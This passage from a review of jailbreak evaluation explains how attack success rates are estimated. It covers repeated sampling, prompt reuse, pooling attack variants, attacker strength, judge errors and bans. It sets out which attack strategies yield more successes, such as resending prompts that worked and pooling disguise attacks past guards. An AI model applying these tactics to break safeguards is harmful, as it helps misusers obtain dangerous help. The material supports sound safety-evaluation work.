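These results are further from real attacks than Feng and colleagues' are. Most of the attacks added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which a chatbot's users can't do. On one model, people found that only 14% of the replies the main judge flagged were harmful. The comparison came out the same way with a stricter judge, whose flags people confirmed 79% of the time. In Feng and colleagues' tests, SABER's average error was only 2.3 points when it forecast 1,000 attempts from 50, but Biroli's results are a reason to trust it less when it forecasts a hundred times as many attempts as were sampled.

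### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A developer may face millions of different prompts, each sent once, rather than thousands of attempts on one request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. The chance that $n$ prompts, each sent once, produce at least one harmful output is

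$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i) .$$

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but testing only 1,000 of them would produce no successes 99% of the time.

Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply, which is informative even when every reply in the test is harmless. Much of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, so they forecast how the highest probability will rise as the number of prompts grows. They extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test, assuming that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

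Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it falls to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

They tested this on prompts seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

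Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled full replies, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, and it was correct in 75% of cases. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

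### What stopping at the first success keeps and loses

If evaluators record which attempt first succeeded for each request, they can compute the attack success rate (ASR) at any number of attempts up to the budget, whereas recording only whether any attempt succeeded gives ASR only at the full budget.

A full record gives a more precise curve from the same number of requests. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on a request and only the third succeeds. A first-success record counts the request as broken at a budget of three. With the full record, the evaluator can ask how often three attempts picked at random from the 100 would include the success, which is 3%. In general, if $k$ of $M$ attempts succeeded, the estimate for a budget of $N$ attempts is

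$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N} ,$$

the chance that a random choice of $N$ attempts includes a success. It is correct on average. Putting $k/M$ into $1 - (1 - p)^N$ gives an answer that is too low on average, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

The first-success record is poor evidence about $p$ for any one request. If the first success comes on attempt $T$, the natural estimate is one success in $T$ attempts, or $1/T$. But some runs succeed early by luck, and these produce very high estimates. The average of $1/T$ is

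$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{t} \, p (1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{-p \ln p}{1 - p} ,$$

which is 0.047 when $p$ is 0.01, nearly five times too high. Continuing to a second success removes the bias. If the second success comes on attempt $T_2$, the average of $1/(T_2 - 1)$ is exactly $p$. A single run still gives only a rough estimate, though.

This bias probably affects the Best-of-N curves at small budgets. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, then averaged over random reorderings of each request's attempts. Reordering a run that stopped on attempt $T$ puts its only success among the first $N$ attempts with probability $N/T$. For a request with a $p$ of 1%, the estimated success rate averages 4.7% at one attempt instead of 1%, and 27% at ten attempts instead of 10%. The figure of 41% at 100 attempts may therefore be too high, but the bias doesn't affect the rate at the full budget.

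Stopping a run at its first flagged reply could also make attacks look less successful. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies by hand and rejected some, but those runs had already ended, so the requests counted as unbroken even though they had attempts left. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this flattened the curve at high budgets, as if the remaining requests could not be broken.

First-success times from many requests can still show how widely difficulty varies, if the model used to fit them allows for the stopping. Under the Beta distribution, the chance that a request first breaks on attempt $t$ is

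$$\left( \prod_{j=0}^{t-2} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j} \right) \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta + t - 1} .$$

Schaeffer and colleagues treated the Best-of-N data as if every request had a fixed number of attempts, but they suggest a correction of this kind in an appendix.

| What the evaluator records | ASR curve | Success rate of fresh attempts on one request | Reuse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
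| Whether the request broke | Only at the full budget | No | No |
| Attempt of the first success | Up to the budget | Very rough and biased if read as 1/T | No |
| Result of every fresh attempt | Up to the budget, more precisely | Yes | No |
| Results of sending a found prompt again | No | No | Yes |

### Sending the same prompt again

Even a full record of fresh attempts doesn't give the reuse probability if every attempt used a different prompt. Suppose an attacker tries each new prompt once, and the prompts' reuse probabilities follow a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$. The SABER example has the same parameters, but here they describe differences between prompts rather than between requests.

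A new prompt works 9.1% of the time on average. Strong prompts are more likely to succeed, so they are overrepresented among the successes. Weighting each prompt by its chance of succeeding gives the average reuse probability of the prompts that worked:

$$\frac{E[r^2]}{E[r]} = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha + \beta + 1} = \frac{1.4}{5.4} \approx 26\% ,$$

where $r$ is a prompt's reuse probability and $E$ means the average over all prompts. Out of 1,000 new prompts, about 91 would work. If the attacker sent those 91 once more, only about 24 would work again.

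Reuse probability varies widely around the average. About 20% of the prompts that worked have a reuse probability below 10%, while about 11% work more than half the time. A prompt that works 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt as one that works 5% of the time, but weak prompts may be far more common. If 95 of every 100 prompts work 5% of the time and the other five work 95% of the time, a success is equally likely to have come from either kind.

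Sending the prompt again separates them quickly. Under the same Beta distribution, ten more tries would change the estimate of 26% as follows.

| Successes in ten further tries | Estimated reuse probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 9 | 68% |

Hughes and colleagues resent successful Best-of-N prompts 100 times each. At a temperature of 1, the text prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% on Claude 3 Opus, 26% on GPT-4o mini, 24% on GPT-4o, and about 15% on the two Gemini models. At a temperature of 0, the averages were slightly higher for every model, but most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. So on these models, a prompt that had succeeded once would usually fail more often than it worked.

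For a typical request to the larger Qwen model, Biroli's fitted model implies that a new variant works about 1.3% of the time, while a variant that has worked once works again about 6% of the time. The variant that has worked once is nearly five times as likely to work as a new one, but it still fails about 94% of the time. Both rates depend on the lenient judge.

An attacker may therefore do better to reuse a prompt that has worked than to try new ones. In the Beta example, sending it three more times gives a 53% chance of at least one further success, compared with 25% for three new prompts.

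### Prompts that fail once

The same reasoning applies to a prompt that has failed once. In the Beta example, one failure lowers its average reuse probability only from 9.1% to 7.4%. Many evaluations judge a finished attack by a single greedy reply, so they miss the probability of a harmful reply under sampling, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated token by token. If a prompt's greedy reply is a refusal but the prompt works 5% of the time under sampling, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

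Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, propose rating a prompt by the most harmful reply that an attacker can expect from $n$ samples:

$$E\left[ \max_{i = 1, \dots, n} h(Y_i) \right] ,$$

where $h$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1 and the $Y_i$ are replies to the same prompt. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, this equals $1 - (1 - r)^n$. They ran four existing attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and stored the prompts from every step of each search. They then replaced the single greedy reply with up to 50 sampled replies, and in some cases up to 500. The table gives the results for three of the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

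| Attack | Gain in success rate | Reduction in computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16 points | 2.7 times |
| AutoDAN (a search that evolves readable prompts) | 21 points | 8.9 times |
| GCG | 37 points | 137.5 times |

The gain in success rate is partly automatic, because more tries give more chances to succeed. The saving in computation is more informative. GCG uses most of its computing power to improve the prompt, but prompts from early in the search already had some chance of working. An attacker could sample replies to those prompts and match the original success rate without finishing the search. Beyer and colleagues also found that most of the optimisation methods did little to make the replies more harmful, which may be why it helped to use the computation for sampling instead.

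## How much more does an attacker reach by varying the attack?

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as the style of persuasion or the number of revisions. Papers often report the success rate for only one combination of settings, usually the best. If that combination fails on a request, an attacker can try another, which may work.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call each combination a variant and propose two measures. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks:

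$$\text{UC} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\big|}{|P|} ,$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of requests that variant $v$ breaks and $P$ is the set of all requests tested. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best variant with the average one:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}} .$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if one variant works and the others hardly ever do.

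Suppose an attacker tries two variants of an attack on ten requests. Variant A breaks requests 1 to 6, and variant B breaks four requests. If those four are requests 1 to 4, B adds nothing because A already breaks them. If they are requests 5 to 8, B adds requests 7 and 8.

| | B breaks requests 1–4 | B breaks requests 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ASR | 60% | 60% |
| Mean ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Variant sensitivity | 0.17 | 0.17 |
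| Union coverage | 60% | 80% |

Only union coverage differs, so readers can't calculate it from the variants' success rates. They need a record of which requests each variant broke.

### Three styles of persuasion

Maple and colleagues first tested PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises its prompt after each failure. They gave that model three sets of instructions, which favour role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. They ran each style for up to three rounds on each of 100 requests. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the pooled result that would follow if one style's success on a request had no bearing on whether the others succeeded.

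| Target | Rounds | Best style | Three styles pooled | Pooled, if successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

After three rounds on Mistral, the appeal to authority succeeded on 69 requests. The other two styles succeeded on 53 and 55, including 19 requests on which the appeal to authority had failed. All three styles failed on the remaining 12.

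The pooled results are close to the last column, so the requests that one style broke did little to predict which ones another would break. The styles may exploit different weaknesses. But chance would produce much the same pattern, because a second run of the same style might also break some requests that the first run missed. Maple and colleagues didn't repeat a single style with the same total budget, so their gains combine the effects of variety and extra tries.

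Their figures allow one comparison at an equal number of replies, between trying all three styles for one round and refining a single style for up to three rounds. With three replies, refinement usually broke more requests. On Mistral, trying all three styles broke 48% of requests, while refining any single style broke 53% to 69%. On Qwen, trying all three broke 66%, which beat refining two of the styles but not refining the appeal to authority. The pooled figures of 88% and 93% are based on up to nine replies per request.

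Maple and colleagues report a variant sensitivity of 0.43 for Mistral and 0.31 for Qwen, but they count the number of rounds as a setting, so the average includes attacks that ran for only one round. Among three-round attacks, the values are 0.14 and 0.11. The large gap between best and average therefore comes mainly from giving some attacks fewer rounds.

### Thirty-six versions of a code

Maple and colleagues' other test used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter code and then sends the request in that code. The 36 variants differed in how many letters the code changed and how many examples came before the request.

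| Target | Best variant | Average variant | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage | Variants that worked, per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 0.86 | 85% | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 0.84 | 43% | 2.3 |

On Llama, the best variant broke fewer than half of the requests that at least one variant could break. However, 24 of the 36 variants never worked on Llama, and leaving them out would cut variant sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.52 without changing union coverage. Variant sensitivity therefore depends as much on which variants the researchers included as on the attack.

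For each model, the best variant used a code that, by the paper's definition, left every letter unchanged. Six variants used this code and differed only in the number of examples. Together they account for 95 of the 100 requests broken on Mistral, 83 of the 85 on Qwen and 31 of the 43 on Llama. So for Mistral and Qwen, most of the coverage came from sending readable requests several times with different numbers of examples, and the codes added little. Maple and colleagues don't report how often the plain requests worked without the attack, which would have shown how much the attack contributed.

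All these targets are small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Maple and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because testing so many variants on them would have cost too much. The gains may be larger or smaller on those models.

Union coverage also doesn't measure how strong each attack is. It counts a request once, whether one variant succeeded or all 36 did, so a new variant raises coverage only by succeeding on a request where all the others failed. On Mistral, every request had at least one successful variant, but on average fewer than six of the 36 succeeded. Each variant produced only one reply per request, so it is unknown whether the successful ones would work again.

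### Pooling different attacks

The case for complementary attacks is stronger when they work in different ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as program code, a cipher or text inside an image. The targets were two small open models that accept pictures, each behind a guard, which is a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the model.

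With the best guard in place, the average attack broke 17% to 20% of 100 requests. The eleven attacks together broke 66% of them on one model and 82% on the other, counting a request as broken if any attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues took this rule from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers. Their fourfold gap can't be compared with the gains from pooling PAIR's styles, because they measured it from the average attack rather than the best one.

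An added step then decoded disguised requests before the guard read them. Eight or nine of the eleven attacks became much less successful, but the pooled success rate with the strongest guard was still 68% on one model and 70% on the other. For 18% to 27% of requests, depending on the guard, only the attack that used program code succeeded. The added step therefore greatly reduced the average success rate across attacks but made little difference to an attacker who could choose among them.

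### When most successes come early

Searching longer doesn't always add much. In one large automated test, attackers tried 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several revisions at once, got slightly more than half of its successes against each Fable model at the first step, and new successes were much rarer by the third. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were also concentrated in the first two rounds. Simple disguises, such as encoding or splitting up the request, worked at most 0.2% of the time, so adding more of them would have changed very little.

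This is evidence against the idea that more variation always reveals much more, but it has limits. As with repeated sampling, attacks succeed on the easiest requests first, so later steps would add fewer successes even if the attacker were improving. TAP also ran for at most three steps, too few to show what a long search would find.

Refining one attack is also different from switching to another. TAP broke 8.8% of the requests on Fable 5.1, and a persuasive rewording with no refinement broke 7.6%. Together they would reach between 8.8%, if the rewording broke only requests that TAP also broke, and 16.4%, if the two broke entirely different requests. The average of the two rates, 8.2%, is therefore lower than their combined reach in either case.

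### Stopping after a success and giving up before one

An evaluator can stop too soon in two ways. Stopping after the first success leaves the attack success rate unchanged but hides how reliably the attack works. Giving up before any success can make the rate too low. For example, an evaluator who moves on after 20 failed attempts at a request counts that request as safe, although a better attack might have succeeded.

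The remedies also differ. Resending a successful prompt would measure its strength. For a request that no prompt has broken, the remedy is more attempts, other variants or a better attacker. Union coverage helps only with unbroken requests.

Many well-known failures of safety testing happened because testers searched too little for attacks that work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences that had looked sound against weak or fixed attacks, and broke most of them with stronger attacks tailored to each defence. *SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. A fixed, handwritten prompt injection succeeded 16% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on Opus 4.8 and never on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but an attacker that learned from its failures broke all three.

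### How a weak attacker lowers the result

When a language model writes the attacks, its ability limits what the evaluation can find. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then ran four jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts each. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best method.

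They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t} .$$

The median of their fitted curves then gives the success rate as

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79 .$$

For a target that scores 85%, the formula gives these results.

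| Attacker's score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 62% | 5% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

The target is the same in every row. An evaluator who used the weakest attacker would report a 1% success rate and might credit the target's safeguards, when much of the result came from the choice of attacker. The attackers in the Claude test were Qwen models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. They were probably much less capable than their targets, which may be another reason later steps yielded so little.

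The formula is a rough guide. The strongest attacker that Panfilov and colleagues tested scored 62%, so the last two rows for this target go beyond their data. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) shows the same effect on newer models. The test used four Gemini models as attackers in 100 scenarios, and Google's defences outside the model were switched off. An attack succeeded if it made the target take an unrelated action, usually a harmless one. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 attempts.

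| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The choice of attacker made little difference on the easiest target, but on Argon it determined whether the test found any successful attacks. Pooling the three weaker attackers would still have produced no successes on Argon after 450 attempts per scenario. Varying the attacker can't make up for weak search if every variant fails on the same hard cases. In a second comparison, 3.8 Flash did break Argon, but only about 1% of the time.

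When Kurakin and colleagues let the Argon attacker continue to a maximum of 320 attempts, its success rate against Argon rose from 13% to 34%. It first succeeded in more scenarios after the first 150 attempts than during them. A drop in new successes over a few steps is therefore weak evidence that a search is nearly complete, at least when a capable attacker can learn from failed attempts.

An attacker's success depends on whether it was trained to attack as well as on its general capability. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that started from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while the trained attacker kept finding successful injections. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities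 in Large Language Models* (2024) describes trained attackers with only 1 billion weights that jailbroke much larger models. So an attacker that scores low on a general test may still be harmful, and an evaluator who picks a highly capable model without training it to attack may miss requests that a trained attacker could break.

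## When does a first success overstate the danger?

A weak judge can overstate the danger by counting a reply as a success even though it gives the attacker nothing useful. More attempts create more chances for this error, so the attack success rate (ASR) can rise without any increase in danger. A weak attacker has the opposite effect, making a model look safer than it is.

### Replies that only look like successes

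Nguyen and colleagues tested their eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gave each reply a risk score. A language model, Qwen3, rated how specific and convincing each reply was. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
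|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. The researchers read one selected Vicuna reply to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 of the replies only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching had counted the attack as successful on all 50.

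Qwen3's 2.7% may not be the true rate. Nobody checked its verdicts against independent human labels, and it helped build the persuasive rewordings, then scored them highest. None of the three judges is always the strictest, since the classifier rejected every science-fiction reply but accepted most of the translated ones.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already found such failures on GPT-4. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the start of a reply that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found nothing an attacker could act on. They wrote the scoring rules that Qwen3 followed:

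$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2} .$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague, incoherent answer therefore scores 0, as a refusal does.

Five people rated 1,361 replies from 0 to 1, the same scale StrongREJECT uses, so that it and other judges could be compared with human ratings. On average, keyword matching scored replies 0.484 higher than people did, the judge that came with the PAIR attack scored them 0.152 higher, and StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 higher. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.161 lower.

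### How false successes accumulate

The judges' results also differed when Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. Keyword matching counted 100% of the requests as broken and Qwen3 counted 50%, as mentioned earlier, while the classifier counted 80%. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. With one answer per request, all three judges had found no successes. The extra attempts exposed failures on roughly half the requests, but they also led keyword matching to count the other half as broken. Some of the replies it wrongly counted were incoherent text containing words from the request.

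If a judge's errors are independent, false successes accumulate by the same formula as true ones, so you can't tell from the shape of an attack success rate (ASR) curve whether the model or the judge is failing.

False successes matter most for models that are hard to break. Suppose the judge accepts every harmful reply and also a share $f$ of harmless ones, here 1%. If the model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, the share of accepted replies that are harmful is $p / (p + (1-p)f)$.

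| True success rate per attempt | True ASR@100 | Reported ASR@100 | Chance that the first accepted reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 9% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% |

In the third row, an evaluator who stops at the first success would stop on a useless reply about ten times out of eleven. The model in the last row never gives harmful help, but its reported ASR is almost as high as the ASR in the row above.

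An error rate of 1% is optimistic for current judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The most accurate, JADES, breaks a request into parts and scores the reply on each. It counted 5.8% of failed replies as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. At 5.8%, at least one false success is more likely than not after 12 failed replies.

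In practice, errors may build up more slowly than this. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the replies in such test sets. Errors also cluster on particular requests. If the judge wrongly marks replies as successes 2% of the time for half the requests and never for the other half, the average error rate is still 1%, but the false ASR after 100 attempts is 43% instead of 63%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how many accepted replies were harmful in actual attacks. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept only the replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge accepted, and collected human ratings of 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful and the other 5,205 harmless. The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.

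That 22% comes from a pool of attacks and models whose proportions don't match any standard benchmark. The paper reports that Best-of-N benefits especially from judge errors, although the original Best-of-N study included hand checks, so its results are less likely to be inflated by them. Even 22% may overstate the danger, since the raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work.

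A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the response harmful ten times in a row. This lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, because the verdict never changed.

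But a judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, and it will make the same mistake every time. The ten-verdict rule also rejects real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The drop therefore measures the number of unstable verdicts rather than false ones.

### Wrong answers from a jailbroken model

Even a good judge may be unable to tell whether a detailed answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

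$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}} .$$

They left refusals out of the accuracy under the jailbreak, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets.

Llama lost the most accuracy on school mathematics. A 70-billion-weight Llama model normally got 94% of these problems right, but the PAIR jailbreak removed up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% right. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy very little. A simple instruction that cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce it at all, so the loss came from the jailbreaks and not from teaching the model to refuse.

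To test real safety training, the researchers reworded school problems to involve bombs or drugs and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with equally odd problems about unicorns and potions. Strange wording alone therefore doesn't explain the fall.

These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found PAIR among the most effective attacks. But their judge gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. The task also matters, because one mistake can make a mathematical answer wrong, whereas an essay meant to deceive people can contain many errors and still deceive them.

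### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was similarly high for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it varied more among newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

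PAIR and TAP, which caused some of the largest losses in the 2025 tests, were not among the 28 attacks in the 2026 study, so its result doesn't show that stronger models answer well under every kind of jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the one with the best accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the right answers would find it harder to choose.

The jailbreaks still reduced performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average. So an attacker may lose almost no performance when asking a strong model for a fact, but may lose a lot when asking it to complete a long project. All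 the models came from Anthropic, where the researchers work, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

### Do stronger attacks lower the quality of answers?

Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to a model without safety training, and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any change in quality had to come from the jailbreak's effect on the model's abilities. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower quality the most. Nikolić and colleagues, however, found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and how much it lowered quality.

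Both studies compared different attacks. Zhu and colleagues also varied the strength of a single attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches automatically for text that gets past the classifiers screening Claude's conversations. Versions that evaded the classifier better did no more damage to the model's answers. The attack evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the science questions.

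A stronger attack can therefore work without lowering answer quality, at least when it acts on a separate classifier and leaves the question readable. For attacks that disguise the question, Zhu and colleagues found that quality fell further as the jailbreak added more text. They conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

An attacker can also choose among attacks. No single jailbreak in Souly and colleagues' tests averaged more than 0.74 on their scale, but taking the highest-scoring of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99 on three models. Some of that gain may come from judging errors, because picking the highest of 37 scores also favours replies that the judge overrated.

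### When two success rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the estimates must be accurate.

They cite a comparison on Llama 2 as an example of the first condition failing. GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%, but GCG got one reply per request, while the rival sampled 392 replies and submitted the most promising one. With that many tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases, so the gap doesn't show that the rival's attempts were better.

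A fair baseline gives the unmodified request as many tries as the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study with the same requests reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and high temperatures can produce rambling text that a judge wrongly counts as a success, so the 83% may be inflated. Still, much of the best jailbreak's apparent power may have come from its extra tries.

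The second condition fails when a judge makes different errors on different models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha) ,$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each.

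| | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks less safe only because the judge is more lenient with its replies. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

The requests themselves may not be harmful either, so a model that answers one hasn't necessarily failed. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten requests supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did.

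When red-teaming only sets out to show that a failure is possible, one success is enough if someone checks that it is real.

### Bans and monitoring

An attack success rate measured over many attempts assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A developer who notices the attempts can close the account, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists bans and reports to the police among a developer's defences. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended.

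Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. The chance of a success before a ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b} .$$

With $b = 5\%$, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds before the ban in only 17% of cases, compared with 63% for 100 attempts without bans. An attack that works half the time still succeeds before the ban in 95% of cases. Bans therefore stop weak attacks much more often than strong ones, and an evaluator who records only that a request broke once can't tell which kind they found.

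These ban rates are invented, and attackers can get around bans. Using five accounts would raise the weak attack's chance of success from 17% to 60%. Bans also can't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded model, or who develops a reliable prompt on one and uses the commercial service only at the end.

The example safety case handles this by measuring effort. Its red team works against safeguards similar to those planned for release. The evaluators plot how many harmful requests each red-team member fulfils against the time spent evading safeguards. If the test includes bans, the time spent getting around them counts as part of the attacker's effort.

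### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

A first success can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the reader infers from it.

| Quantity | Inference from a first success | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Useful help obtained | The attacker got what they asked for | Too pessimistic if the judge is lenient or the answer is wrong |
| Share of requests that the model really answers | It equals the reported ASR | Too pessimistic if false successes build up over many attempts |
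| Success rate of fresh attempts | One success in $T$ attempts means a rate of $1/T$ | Too pessimistic on average |
| Reliability of the prompt that worked | It will always work again | Too pessimistic for most prompts |
| Reliability of the prompt that worked | It works no more often than a new prompt | Too optimistic |
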